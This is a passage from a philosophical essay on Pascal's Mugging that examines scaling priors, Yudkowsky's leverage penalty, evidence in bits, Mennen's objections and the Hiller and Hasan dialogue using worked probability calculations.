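| 1,024 | 1 in 16 | 64 | 1 in 256 | 4 |
| 1,048,576 | 1 in 512 | 2,048 | 1 in 262,144 | 4 |
| 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) | 1 in 524,288 | about 2.1 million | 1 in 275 billion | 4 |

These figures assume that the mugger certainly has one of the mechanisms. A more suspicious agent can multiply these figures by the probability that the mugger has any mechanism. If that probability is one in 10 quadrillion, every offer is worth at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ utils under the second prior, so the agent always keeps its wallet. Under the first prior, a promise of 4⁵³ utils (about 8 × 10³¹) is still worth 1.8 utils, so the agent pays.

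The second prior gives each mechanism a probability of 3 divided by its cap. *Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* gives a similar answer, putting the prior for a world able to supply n at the order of 1/n or lower. A probability inversely proportional to the cap works here because the only possible caps are powers of 4. If any whole number could be the cap, these probabilities would add up to infinity, so no consistent prior could use them. The rule should therefore apply to the total probability of all caps of n or more, which has to fall at least as fast as 1/n.

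Like the proportional agent, an agent with the second prior is still vulnerable to a mugger who offers to give as much as he can. If he has a mechanism, the expected payoff from an offer of up to 4ᵏ utils is 3k + 1. An agent that assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to his having any mechanism will therefore give up 1 util for an offer of up to 4³³⁴ utils, a number with just over 200 digits.

A commenter on the 2010 post invented "Pascal's Reformed Mugger", who grants the agent, once only, whatever amount of utility it asks for and wants nothing in return. The offer brings out the difference between these priors. An agent with a floor can't choose an amount, since a larger request is always better in expectation. An agent with the first prior has the same difficulty, even though it believes that every mechanism has a cap. An agent with the second prior is indifferent between asking for 4, 16, 64 or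 any higher power of 4. It would need a prior that falls even faster to have one best request.

### Four claimed mechanisms

These priors are artificial. An agent who hears a real claim has to use what it knows about the mechanism to judge the claim's credence, cap and reliability. Four examples show how differently these three can combine.

| Claimed mechanism | Credence | Cap | Reliability as the promise grows |
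|---|---|---|---|
| Personal wealth | High for small fortunes | The stranger's fortune | Falls as the promise uses up more of the fortune |
| Medical treatment | Depends on trials and biology | The healthy life it could add | Fairly steady up to the cap |
| Control of a simulation | Minute | None, if the outside computer has no limit | No obvious reason to fall |
| New physical theory | Can approach 1 with good data | Finite but possibly enormous | Small but steady |

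The example of personal wealth supports Baumann best, since a stranger is less likely to have a large sum than a small one, and less willing to part with it. A medical treatment is closer to what the 2010 post describes. Suppose a doctor offers a drug with a one in ten chance of adding twenty happy years, or about 7,300 days. The same drug would provide the first extra year and the tenth, so doubt about the drug applies to both. But nobody would believe that it could add a million days, which is more than 2,700 years.

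The cap on a treatment isn't always so clear. Commenters on the 2010 post argued over whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, belongs with magic or with speculative investment. One pointed out that a cryonics organisation has other customers who trust it, some scientific evidence that its process could work, and at least one life insurer willing to deal with it. All of this raises the credence above what a stranger's word would justify. Another said that cryonics becomes magic if the promise is an awakening after the Singularity, a hypothetical runaway acceleration of technology. That promise changes the cap, even though the freezing is the same. A patient who wakes to another thirty years gains about 11,000 days, while the gain for one who wakes in a world that has abolished ageing has no obvious limit.

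Controlling a simulation requires much more than the word "magic" suggests. Yudkowsky observed in 2007 that it would require our world to be a simulation, the computer running it to be able to handle arbitrarily large finite programs, and the mugger to be in contact with an operator outside. In *Pascal's Muggle* he suggests that a full formal description of such a scenario might take more than 332 bits. If each bit halves the prior probability, 332 bits reduce it to about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

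A prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would be an adequate answer to a promise of a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives, since the promise would then be worth about one life in expectation. But most of the bits in the mechanism's description describe the outer world and the operator, and the agent has to count them only once. Yudkowsky's mugger also promises a googolplex lives, or 10 to the power of a googol. Multiplying that by 10⁻¹⁰⁰ only subtracts 100 from an exponent of 10¹⁰⁰. Only a description on the order of a googol bits long would bring the expected payoff back down.

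The physical theory also comes from *Pascal's Muggle*. A physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, and that fit all the telescope data. If the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create around a googolplex people, provided we don't destroy ourselves first. This example has no mugger asking for money, and it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

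One of Yudkowsky's characters estimates that a person alive today has at least a one in ten trillion share of the influence over that future. Multiplying by this share lowers the exponent by only 13. The mechanism's cap is therefore too high to give practical protection. However, the telescope data support the theory, and it would be a different kind of mistake to use a prior that rules it out merely because of the number of people involved.

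### Resources, steps and goodwill

A defender of Baumann can accept all of this but dispute the claim that reliability stays constant as the reward grows. Supplying more happy days takes more resources, more goodwill from the supplier, and more steps that might go wrong. An aunt who would certainly keep a promise of £100 might hesitate over £10,000.

This is partly persuasive, but Pascal's probability still has to fall at least as fast as 1/n as the size of the promise, n, grows. If Pascal starts at 10⁻¹⁶ for a promise of 1 util and halves his probability every time the promise grows tenfold, he pays for a promise of 10²³ days.

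The decline must also apply to every mechanism in which Pascal has any credence. If he is 99% sure that an Operator's reliability falls in proportion to the size of the promise, but gives a 1% chance that it stays constant, his probability that the promise will be kept never falls below 10⁻¹⁸, so he accepts any promise above 10¹⁸ utils.

Goodwill is the weakest part of the reply when the mechanism is a simulation. The aunt loses a pound for every pound she gives, but an operator who changes a number in a program might lose only idle computing time. Bostrom's mugger also supplies a motive that doesn't depend on the sum. He calls the deal foreign trade, says that Pascal's currency is worth a lot in the Seventh Dimension, and mentions the many orphans who will benefit.

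The number of planning steps needn't grow either. A program that runs one happy day can run n of them by repeating the same instructions, so a programmer can go from a quintillion days to 3↑↑↑3 by changing only the line that sets n.

A commenter on the 2010 post made a related point, that simple causes can have very wide effects. A short program might interfere with other computations by flipping their sign bits, the digits that record whether a number is positive or negative. If one such bit determined whether a vast number of simulated people were happy or miserable, flipping it would change all their lives. The commenter added that if we might be inside a computation open to such interference, it isn't obvious that improbability and utility cancel out.

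The flip takes the same effort for ten people as for 10¹⁰⁰, but it can affect only people who already exist. A defender of scaling could therefore still argue that a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people is improbable. The example shows only that the intervention itself needn't become less reliable as its effects grow.

The reply is stronger when it appeals to computing resources, because even a short program takes longer to run for n days than for one. Yudkowsky considered penalising any hypothesis that needs a lot of computing time or memory. He called this a hack that solves the problem, but worried that it might not be true. By the same reasoning, we should suspect that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop would take less computation.

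A more modest version of the objection is that long computations tend to break down, even if large universes are not improbable. Suppose the Operator's machine has a probability e of failing on each simulated day, and that any failure ruins the whole delivery. The probability of delivering all n days is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which eventually falls much faster than 1/n. The mugger can still win by promising about 1/e days, which maximizes the expected payoff. If e is 10⁻²⁰ and Pascal's credence in an honest Operator is 10⁻¹⁶, a promise of 10²⁰ days has an expected value of about 3,700 utils. Pascal is safe only if the machine fails more often than about 4 times in 10¹⁷ days.

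Pascal doesn't know the failure rate of a computer in another universe, so he might treat every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaging (1 − e)ⁿ over all those rates gives exactly 1/(n + 1), so the expected payoff of a promise of n days can never exceed his credence in the Operator. This is the best result available to the reply, because it derives a decline of about one in n from uncertainty about a machine, without referring to what Pascal values.

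It depends on the assumption that a failure on the last day cancels all the earlier days, which is odd when the days are happy ones. If Pascal keeps the days he has already enjoyed, his expected number of days is 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(n + 1), which grows without limit as n increases. The sum grows so slowly that, at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger would need to promise a number of days with over 4 quadrillion digits, but a tower of five threes is easily large enough.

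The result also depends on the operator having no backup. Suppose he runs two copies that fail independently, and restores a failed copy overnight from the other. Both have to fail on the same day to ruin the delivery, so the daily failure rate drops from e to e². If Pascal's uncertainty about e is unchanged, then even if a double failure cancels everything, the average reliability for large n becomes about 0.89/√n. The expected payoff again grows without limit, and Pascal pays for any promise above about 1.3 × 10³² days.

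## The leverage penalty and what it does with evidence

A simulation in another universe might never break down, and its operator might be glad to help any number of people. But the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that if the fate of n people depends on one person's choice, it would be a remarkable coincidence for Pascal to be that person. This is improbable regardless of the machine or its operator.

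In the comments under Yudkowsky's 2007 post, Hanson suggested assuming that states in which huge numbers of people suffer have a "low correlation with what any random person claims" to be able to bring about. He thought this more promising than simply assuming that such states are improbable. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, replied that the low correlation was easy to prove, and Yudkowsky then saw why. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over each other's existence, so almost all of them must be powerless. According to LessWrong's wiki, it follows that the prior probability of having such control should fall by about as much as the utility at stake rises.

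### Counting the people in control

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty and gives a fuller argument for it. Most events have many causes, so he defines sole responsibility loosely. He allows up to ten people to share responsibility for a decision, and up to ten decisions of similar weight to settle a person's fate. The probability that a randomly chosen person is responsible in this sense for the fates of n people is then at most 100/n.

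The figure comes from counting lines of responsibility in a world of N people. A line runs from each person to everyone who shares responsibility for one of the decisions that settled his or her fate. Nobody starts more than 10 × 10 = 100 lines, so there are at most 100N lines in total. Anyone responsible for the fates of n people receives n lines, so there can be at most 100N/n such people, a fraction 100/n of the population. In a world of 10 billion, at most 1,000 people could each be responsible for the fates of a billion.

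This count is the best independent reason anyone has offered for a scaling prior. It doesn't depend on the mechanism, because only a few people can be in charge of the n people, whether those n owe their lives to magic, a simulation or a new source of energy. It doesn't depend on values either, since someone who cared nothing for the n people would have to accept the same fraction. The complaint that a scaling prior adjusts beliefs to suit a utility function therefore doesn't apply to it. Unlike the limit from Markov's inequality, the count also holds after Pascal has granted a small chance of unlimited magic.

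### From a fraction to a probability

To turn a fraction of the population into a probability, Pascal has to assume that, if the mugger's story is true, he was equally likely to be any of the people in it.

Take Pascal's own figures, a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ that the Operator is real and a reliability of one in ten, and change the offer to saving the lives of n people in a world that includes Pascal. Suppose that a real Operator would approach only one of them, and that liars make the same offer to one person in a million. If the Operator is real, Pascal had a 1/n chance of being the person he approached. If not, Pascal had a one in a million chance of hearing the offer from a liar. The odds that the offer is genuine are therefore

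(10⁻¹⁵ × 1/n) ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹/n.

Multiplying by the reliability and by n lives gives an expected payoff of 10⁻¹⁰ lives for any n. There is no longer a floor, even though Pascal believes in magic as much as before and still thinks it would work as well for a quintillion people as for ten.

A probability as low as 1/3↑↑↑3 comes from the mugger's claim itself. One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* objected that nobody could gather enough evidence in a lifetime to justify such a low probability, but it doesn't rest on observation. Similarly, if a man says he has won a lottery with n tickets, his own claim gives us the reason to doubt him, and we don't need any data about lotteries to see how strong that reason is.

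The assumption that Pascal could have been anyone in the story is easier to dispute. A commenter in the 2007 discussion imagined a mugger who makes sure his victims know that they are victims. Pascal knows he isn't one of them, so it is unclear why he should count them. The penalty applies only if he first assumes he could have been any of the n people, including those who know they are powerless, and then treats his unusual position as evidence against the story. The commenter pointed out that this commits him to physicist Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument. According to that argument, we would be living surprisingly early if trillions of humans were still to come, so our place in history is evidence that there will be fewer.

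The self-indication assumption, which some people use to avoid the Doomsday Argument, gives a world more credence the more people it contains. If the ordinary world has 10 billion people, the assumption multiplies the odds of the Operator's world by n/10¹⁰, which cancels the 1/n. Pascal's probability that the mugger will deliver then settles at 10⁻²⁰, and the expected payoff exceeds one life once the mugger promises more than 10²⁰ lives. Bostrom rejected the assumption in the 2007 discussion. The usual objection is that it would make a philosopher almost certain, without any experiment, that the universe is as crowded as the available theories allow. Pascal can reasonably refuse to use it, but his defence against the mugger then depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence.

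The count also requires a finite world. An infinite world could contain infinitely many people with power over n others and infinitely many without it, and the fraction would depend on the order in which they were counted. Yudkowsky suspects that if problems arise only with infinity, infinity itself may be the problem. In the discussion of *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, the follow-up to Alex Mennen's 2017 critique, a participant raises the possibility of an infinite universe in which no location is easier to specify than any other. Pascal would then have no natural way to say how likely he was to occupy one position rather than another.

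### Bystanders and a planetary lottery

Another commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* asked about bystanders who hear the mugger's offer. They have no power over anyone, so it seems they could believe the mugger while his victim could not. The commenter imagined some bystanders stepping forward to help, until others pointed out that interfering would cut the chance of success by a factor of 3↑↑↑3.

In reply, someone described a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people on which a woman named Catherine wins the lottery. An official arrives and asks for her identity card to verify her claim. But one person in 3↑↑3 (about 7.6 trillion) is dressing as an official that day and taking people's cards as a prank. Suppose the prize is 3↑↑3 times as good as losing the card is bad. Catherine should still keep her card, because there are 3↑↑↑3 ÷ 3↑↑3 impostors, far more than 3↑↑3, and only one real official.

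Her neighbours should reach the same conclusion, because they have seen the same official and the proportion of officials who are genuine doesn't depend on who is looking. The commenter concluded that only the ratio of real offers to false ones matters, and that there is no special penalty for being the person in control.

This answers the bystander objection and agrees with the calculation for Pascal, where the result depended heavily on the one in a million liars. Genuine offers reach one person in n, while false ones reach a fixed share of the population, so a larger n makes genuine offers rarer relative to false ones. If nobody ever made such an offer falsely, hearing one would be excellent evidence that it was true.

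The commenter also pointed out that the mugger could get around the penalty by describing a small population and promising 3↑↑↑3 years of satisfaction, or by promising to create new people.

The leverage penalty is harder to apply to new people because their existence depends on Pascal's choice. If he pays a genuine Operator, the world will contain n people and his own position will have been a great coincidence, but if he refuses, they will never exist and there will have been no coincidence. The delivery probability assumes that Pascal pays, so it includes the penalty. But Pascal then has to treat his own decision to pay as evidence that the Operator is a fraud. Paying five dollars can't make an Operator any less real, so someone who considers only what his payment would cause has no reason to apply the penalty here.

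### A long life for one person

Bostrom's mugger promises happy days to Pascal himself, so the only person affected is the one making the choice. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* raised a similar case, in which a man on television promises a vast number of happy years to everyone who sends him five dollars. Yudkowsky answered that one can count centuries of life instead of people. Each moment of a life needs something to produce it, so one can also count causal nodes, the events in the network of causes and effects. In a finite network, only a tiny fraction of nodes can have special control over n others.

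The commenter replied with a madman who has an immortality drug and a self-repairing spaceship. Unless you give him five dollars, he will strap you into the ship for the 3↑↑↑3 years that the universe has left. One reader said that the ship would need an annual failure rate of about 1 in 3↑↑↑3, but this repeats the argument from breakdowns, which spare copies weaken. Another applied the Doomsday Argument to a single life. If you were going to live for 3↑↑↑3 years, you would be very unlikely to find yourself at the beginning.

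The leverage penalty seems at first to work well for Bostrom's Pascal. Suppose he will live for 30,000 days without magic and n days with it. Today is one day in 30,000 if the mugger is lying and one in n if he isn't, so the penalty multiplies Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ credence in the mugger's offer by 30,000/n. His expected payoff is then about 3 × 10⁻¹² days for any large n.

But the same reasoning gives wrong answers in ordinary life. Suppose half of all people die at 40 and half at 80. A 20-year-old woman who treats today as a random day of her own life will conclude that she is twice as likely to die at 40 as at 80, because being 20 takes up twice as large a share of a 40-year life. Yet half of all 20-year-olds will reach 80. To get this right, she must treat today as a random day from all people's lives, because the short-lived and the long-lived spend equally many days at age 20.

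If Pascal makes the same correction, he loses most of his protection. Yudkowsky puts the number of humans who have ever lived at about a hundred billion. At 30,000 days each, that is 3 × 10¹⁵ days, and adding n days to Pascal's life hardly makes today more surprising until n exceeds that total. His expected payoff can now approach 10⁻¹⁶ × 3 × 10¹⁵, or 0.3 utils. He still keeps his wallet, which is worth 1 util, but he would hand it over if he thought the universe held ten other civilisations of the same size. It would be strange if whether he should trust the mugger depended on the existence of distant aliens.

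Treating the days of one life like separate people is also somewhat doubtful. A participant in the discussion observed that Yudkowsky in 2013 remembers being Yudkowsky in 2012, but not the other way round. Counting causal nodes avoids questions about identity and memory, but it requires the stranger assumption that Pascal is a random sample from all causal nodes. Most of these are events in rocks and stars, and it's hard to see why he should regard himself that way.

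Commenters in 2007 found other stakes that a count of people leaves out. The mugger could threaten 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs, or one giant mind whose death would matter as much as 3↑↑↑↑3 human deaths. One commenter said that, in general, the penalty fails unless the agent uses the same measure for what matters and for who it might have been. If Pascal cares about pigs but doesn't think he might have been a pig, then pigs add to the stakes without adding to the penalty. So does a single happy day n times as intense as any other.

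One commenter's counterexample, which involves many people, is less successful. A Matrix Lord runs simulations of human civilisation one after another. In each run he approaches a few people and offers, for five dollars, to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex runs. The commenter estimated that perhaps one node in a billion would then have colossal influence, so being one of them would be no great coincidence. But if most people refuse, as the commenter supposed, the specks accumulate. A later run receives specks from up to a googolplex earlier refusals, spread among only a few billion people. That is more than could fit in a human lifetime, which is why Yudkowsky limits the number of decisions that can determine one person's fate.

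### How many bits a promise needs

Bits are a convenient unit for evidence. One bit doubles the odds, so b bits correspond to a likelihood ratio of 2ᵇ, and a hypothesis with a prior of 1 in 2ᵇ needs about b bits to reach even odds. A person who watches a hundred flips of a fair coin receives about 100 bits in favour of the exact sequence that occurred, which had a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

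Yudkowsky uses this to show that the penalty doesn't rule out great influence. He supposes, very roughly, that the galaxies within reach could one day support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that whether they do depends on the 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far. With an allowance of ten fateful decisions, the prior probability of being among those humans is

10¹¹ × 10 ÷ 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸.

Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes send the brain about a million bits every second. The sight of an ordinary room on Earth plausibly occurs in only 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ centuries, so seeing one favours being an early human by about 10⁶⁹ to 1. Someone who thinks that later simulations reproduce this sight 10²⁰ times for every original should expect to have less influence, though perhaps still a great deal.

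He also warns against a false modesty that would cancel all such evidence. If a person assumes he is one of the deluded people who think they are important, and treats each new observation as part of the delusion, he could never come to believe even a one-in-a-million claim about himself.

| Claim | Prior under a 1/n penalty | Evidence needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal can save a million people | 10⁻⁶ | 20 bits |
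| Early humans decide the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life | 10⁻⁶⁸ (with the allowances above) | 226 bits |
| Pascal can save a googol people | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 332 bits |
| Pascal can save a googolplex people | 1 in a googolplex | about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits |

Nobody could obtain the amount of evidence in the last row. A person who sees for a century at a megabit a second takes in about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits of data. Yudkowsky assumes that each bit of data has at least a one in a trillion chance of being wrong, so each can supply at most 40 bits of evidence, for a total of about 10¹⁷. Even the limit he calls absurdly generous, a likelihood ratio of 10 to the power of 10²⁶, is only about 3 × 10²⁶ bits.

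A commenter objected that he was confusing data with evidence. One bit of data could settle any question if the agent had been certain enough beforehand that it would never see that bit. This is mathematically right, but as another commenter replied, nobody should be that certain about what he will see. If Pascal has a one in a trillion chance of hallucinating a hole in the sky, seeing one can't multiply his odds by more than a trillion.

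### The Muggle and the physicist

Yudkowsky calls an agent in this condition a Pascal's Muggle. In his story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the Muggle refuses because the prior probability of having so much influence is one in a googolplex. A gap then opens in the sky and shows the mugger sitting at a keyboard, while people in the next street scream. He offers to rearrange the planets so that observatories can confirm it. The Muggle admits that the man may well be a Matrix Lord, but remains absolutely certain that he won't save a googolplex people.

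A few days later, a colleague at the physics institute where the Muggle works shows him dark-energy equations that imply our descendants could create a googolplex people. He tells her that the equations must be wrong, however well they fit the telescope data, because if they were right, people alive today would have too much influence.

This is a much worse result than refusing a mugger, since nobody is trying to trick the physicist. Strictly, the penalty applies to the equations and our influence taken together, so the Muggle could accept the equations if he were certain that nobody would ever use them, or that nothing we do could affect whether they did. But he would need to be wrong less than about once in a googolplex times. He has no evidence about the future that could justify such confidence, so this belief about history would also be absurd.

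The example also shows that evidence must bear on who controls the mechanism to defeat the penalty. Telescope data can establish that the mechanism exists, but if there are going to be a googolplex people, many of them may see the same data, and almost none of them will be early enough to decide whether the others exist. Catherine learns very little from proof that the lottery took place. She needs to see something that losers seldom see, such as her own number on the winning list.

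A plausible mechanism does not reduce the penalty, because the factor of 1/n would apply in full even if Pascal were certain that the mechanism existed. Evidence that he is the person in control can overcome the penalty for stakes of 10⁸⁰ or a googol. For a googolplex, no evidence can make the claim probable, although evidence can still change what he does.

### Paying in proportion to the evidence

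Yudkowsky noticed this while working on *Pascal's Muggle*. Suppose the victim starts with a probability of 1/n, and seeing the sky open has a likelihood ratio of a billion because that morning he would have given it less than a one in a billion chance. His probability rises to 10⁹/n. Multiplying that by n lives gives an expected value of a billion lives, so he hands over the five dollars while insisting that the mugger is almost certainly lying.

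The number of lives promised, n, cancels, so for any promise well above a billion lives, the value of the offer depends only on the evidence. The mugger gains nothing by changing 3↑↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑4. If he produces evidence a thousand times stronger, the offer becomes a thousand times more valuable. This response to evidence is reasonable, and far better than ignoring even evidence that appears in the sky.

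For an offer with no evidence behind it, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the same formula gives one life for five dollars. Yudkowsky admits this would be a bargain. With his full allowance of 100/n, it would be a hundred lives. So an agent using the leverage penalty would pay even the first mugger unless it also had a low credence in the mechanism, which is one reason Yudkowsky adds a complexity penalty. With Pascal's figures, which include a low credence, the bare offer is worth 10⁻¹⁰ lives. The open sky would raise that to a tenth of a life, which is still worth paying five dollars for.

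Yudkowsky was uneasy with the repair and called the reasoning "overly clever". He didn't like someone paying while claiming a probability of about 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 that the money would do any good. He thought he would react to the sky by admitting that he had been wrong and listening very carefully.

Mennen turned this unease into an argument. Suppose that after opening the sky, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, then something else unlikely is also true, such as that a certain outsider will win tomorrow's race. Most people would consider a small bet on the outsider at long odds. An agent with the leverage penalty would see no reason to, because the tip depends on the promise, and the agent still gives the promise a probability of practically zero. Yet the same agent has just paid five dollars because of that promise. Mennen concludes that hardly anyone believes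 the probabilities that the penalty requires, and that people must have some other reason for refusing the mugger.

### Evidence that the agent only imagines

If Yudkowsky would take the mugger seriously after seeing the sky open, the mugger can ask why he doesn't do so already. Seeing the sky open can't have a likelihood ratio greater than 10 to the power of 10²⁶, so it could make the claim reasonably probable only if the prior probability was already at least about 1 in 10 to the power of 10²⁶. Even that prior, multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, makes the offer irresistible before the sky opens.

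Yudkowsky, writing as the victim in this dialogue, agrees that his position is logically incoherent but defends it on the ground that his computing power is limited. He compares it to a case in mathematics where someone gives a theorem a probability of 50%, and then a friend points out a lemma that seems likely to be true and implies the theorem. The person now gives the theorem and the lemma together a probability of 90%, more than he first gave the theorem alone, because he has discovered something about what his own assumptions imply.

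In the same way, Yudkowsky says, a person who gives a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence of 10¹⁰ to 1 in its favour shouldn't just raise it to 10⁻⁹⁰. He should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was a mistake. But the mugger must produce the evidence, not just ask the victim to imagine it.

Mennen replies that the comparison supports the mugger. In the mathematical case, the person only has to think of the lemma, and he can think of the open sky just as easily. Suppose he decides that after such a display he would give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling the truth, and that he has a 10⁻¹² chance of ever seeing one. Then he must already give the mugger's claim a probability of at least

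10⁻¹² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁵.

If he insists on 1/3↑↑↑3 instead, he can't give the display a probability above 1,000/3↑↑↑3, and he has no grounds for being that sure he will never see it.

Yudkowsky's other defence was that he has to give most hypotheses tiny probabilities, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Mennen replies that, by Yudkowsky's own limits, a person could consider far fewer than 10 to the power of 10²⁶ mutually exclusive hypotheses. The person could therefore give each one a probability of 1 divided by that number without the total exceeding 1.

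Mennen has the stronger argument, at least about what a prior can do. An agent that plans to abandon its probabilities as soon as the sky opens has no fixed prior, only numbers to use until something surprising happens. To include the plan in its prior, it would have to assign some probability now to the counting argument being wrong. If Pascal assigns that a probability of 1 in 1,000, and would go back to 10⁻¹⁶ if the argument were wrong, the floor returns at 10⁻¹⁹. Without the plan he is coherent, but he still disbelieves the mugger after the sky opens.

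### Choosing before the offer arrives

Mennen's last objection concerns when the agent chooses. In updateless decision theory, an agent picks the policy that looks best before it has learned anything about its own situation, then follows that policy whatever it learns. Mennen applies this to a story about n copies of the same person. A Matrix Lord, disguised as an ordinary human, tells one copy about his powers without offering any evidence. If that copy refuses to pay five dollars, he kills all the others, who never hear or hallucinate such a claim.

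The leverage penalty protects only an agent that waits to find out where it is before deciding. Suppose Pascal gives this story a probability of 10⁻³⁰. After hearing the offer, he can say that he had only a 1/n chance of being the copy the Lord approached, and apply the penalty. But if he is choosing a policy for every copy, it doesn't matter which of them hears the offer, because one of them certainly will if the story is true. Paying then saves about n × 10⁻³⁰ lives in expectation, which is worth five dollars for any large enough n.

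Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied to both Yudkowsky and Mennen in December 2017, also thinks about policies, but he refuses to pay the mugger in the alley. He puts the probability of a Matrix Lord much higher than five in a googolplex, but still won't pay, because paying people for big numbers encourages others to invent them. Similarly, robbers carry guns because their victims give money to people with guns. Mowshowitz does pay once the sky has opened, because a man who can do that has easier ways to get five dollars, so paying him won't encourage ordinary liars.

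This explains why so many people would refuse before the display and pay after it, without requiring anyone to assign a probability of one in a googolplex. A reader objected that encouraging liars does harm in the everyday world, and that without a leverage penalty, a small chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs any such harm. Mowshowitz answered that his decision also reflects what similar people do in other worlds, including the simulated ones, where a policy of paying would attract liars too.

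The number of people liars could rob in those worlds does increase with n. But if liars approach one person in a million, a policy of always paying would cost the n simulated people five dollars per million of them. On Pascal's figures, a real Operator has a one in ten chance of saving them all.

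## Muggers who change the terms, and whether opposite possibilities cancel

So far, the mugger has improved his offer only by naming a larger number. He can also wait until Pascal has settled on his probabilities and then change something else about the deal. In Hiller and Hasan's continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger does this, and Pascal's final defence doesn't depend on a scaling prior.

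### Pascal's function

The mugger begins by repeating Bostrom's question about how likely he is to keep any promise. Pascal objects that the mugger might promise something impossible, such as a round square chocolate cake, so the mugger agrees to promise only what is possible. Pascal then offers a range of probabilities, from one in 10 quadrillion down to "infinitesimally above zero". The mugger wants a proper lower bound, and when Pascal won't name one before hearing the reward, he asks for a function instead.

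For a promise of x days of bliss, Pascal gives a delivery probability of

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

This probability is about one in a billion for a promise of a single day. The expected payoff is x / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), which is less than a millionth of a day for every x. Pascal is therefore safe from any single promise.

But the mugger persuades him to calculate an average over all the promises he might hear. Pascal guesses that the mugger will promise n days with probability 1/2ⁿ, so he adds up n / (2ⁿ × 10⁶ × (n + 1,000)) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The total is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ days. (Hiller and Hasan's Pascal makes it 1 × 10⁻⁹, which doesn't affect the argument.)

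A woman appears in the alley, and the mugger introduces her as his Boss. She has arranged that whenever he promises x days, 2ˣ others like him will silently promise Pascal x days each. The mugger says that each of them is at least as likely to deliver as he is, so Pascal should multiply every term in his sum by 2ⁿ. The terms become n / (10⁶ × (n + 1,000)), which approach a millionth, so the sum grows without limit. Pascal gives the story about the others only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) of being true, but the sum still grows without limit when he divides every term by 10¹⁸.

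The mugger can succeed without an infinite sum. Suppose he promises 84 days, so that 2⁸⁴ others have supposedly promised 84 days each. Given Pascal's function and his doubts about the story, the offer is worth 1.5 utils, and the wallet is worth 1.

Pascal compares the deal to the St. Petersburg game, which he played last week. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins 2ⁿ rubles if n heads came first. The chance of exactly n heads is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so each possible n adds half a ruble to the expected prize, making it infinite. Pascal paid a million rubles to play and won four. The mugger replies that his own offer is harder to refuse, because a casino can't have an unlimited bank, but Pascal has already admitted that the mugger might have unlimited powers. The offer is also always open, since anyone can imagine that the next person they meet is secretly the mugger.

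Pascal then switches to a function that falls exponentially. When 2ˣ others are making the same promise, he gives each promise a probability of

1 / (10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000)).

His average over possible promises is now about 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ days. Dividing by 10 quadrillion for his doubts about the others reduces it to 5.3 × 10⁻²⁴ days. (The dialogue gives 10⁻²⁵.) The mugger concedes that such mathematics can protect the wallet.

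He shouldn't have conceded that for this function. Pascal's average is tiny only because he thinks large promises are unlikely, but that no longer lowers the offer's value once he has heard one. For large x, 2ˣ promises of x days are worth about x / 10⁶ days, or x / 10²² after Pascal divides by 10 quadrillion. If the mugger promises 10²⁴ days and claims the matching number of friends, the offer is worth 100 utils. Pascal should have checked each possible promise separately instead of averaging over them.

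### Fixed and revised priors

The mugger complains instead that the new function is ad hoc. Pascal admits that his only reason for it is to stop the sum from diverging, and decides he has only four options.

| What Pascal can do | Why it fails, according to the dialogue |
|---|---|
| Give a function with a floor | The mugger can promise enough to outweigh it |
| Give a function that falls in step with the promise | The offer becomes something like a St. Petersburg game |
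| Give a function that falls much faster, and change it when the mugger adds something | The changes are ad hoc |
| Refuse to give a function | This is also ad hoc, and he might have to refuse to give probabilities for other things |

The third row combines two things that don't have to go together. A function can fall very fast without ever changing.

Pascal's original function depends only on the number of days. It doesn't cover the case where 2ˣ friends make the same promise, so he has to invent an answer when the Boss arrives. A prior fixed in advance would already include an answer. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) writes a different sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, in which Pascal plans how to deal with the muggers he may meet tomorrow. After he meets one, his probabilities will be the ones he has today, conditional on how that mugger looks. Someone with a prior like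 this may trust the mugger much less after hearing about the Boss, but his prior hasn't changed, and he could have written down the new probability beforehand.

The complaint about changing functions therefore doesn't apply to a fixed prior. But the mugger also complains that Pascal has no independent reason for his numbers, and the envelope doesn't give him one. If Pascal had chosen an exponential function years ago just to protect his wallet, he would still have no independent reason for it.

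He does have a better answer available, though. Suppose his original function had covered the total number of days that everyone promised him. With the Boss's help, the mugger is offering about x × 2ˣ days. If the friends will either all deliver or all fail, Pascal's probability that they deliver is

1 / (10⁶ × (x × 2ˣ + 1,000)),

and the expected payoff is still less than a millionth of a day. For any x above 1, this probability is lower than the one from his exponential function. So the revision that seemed so desperate is actually more generous to the mugger than Pascal's original function would have been if he had applied it to the total.

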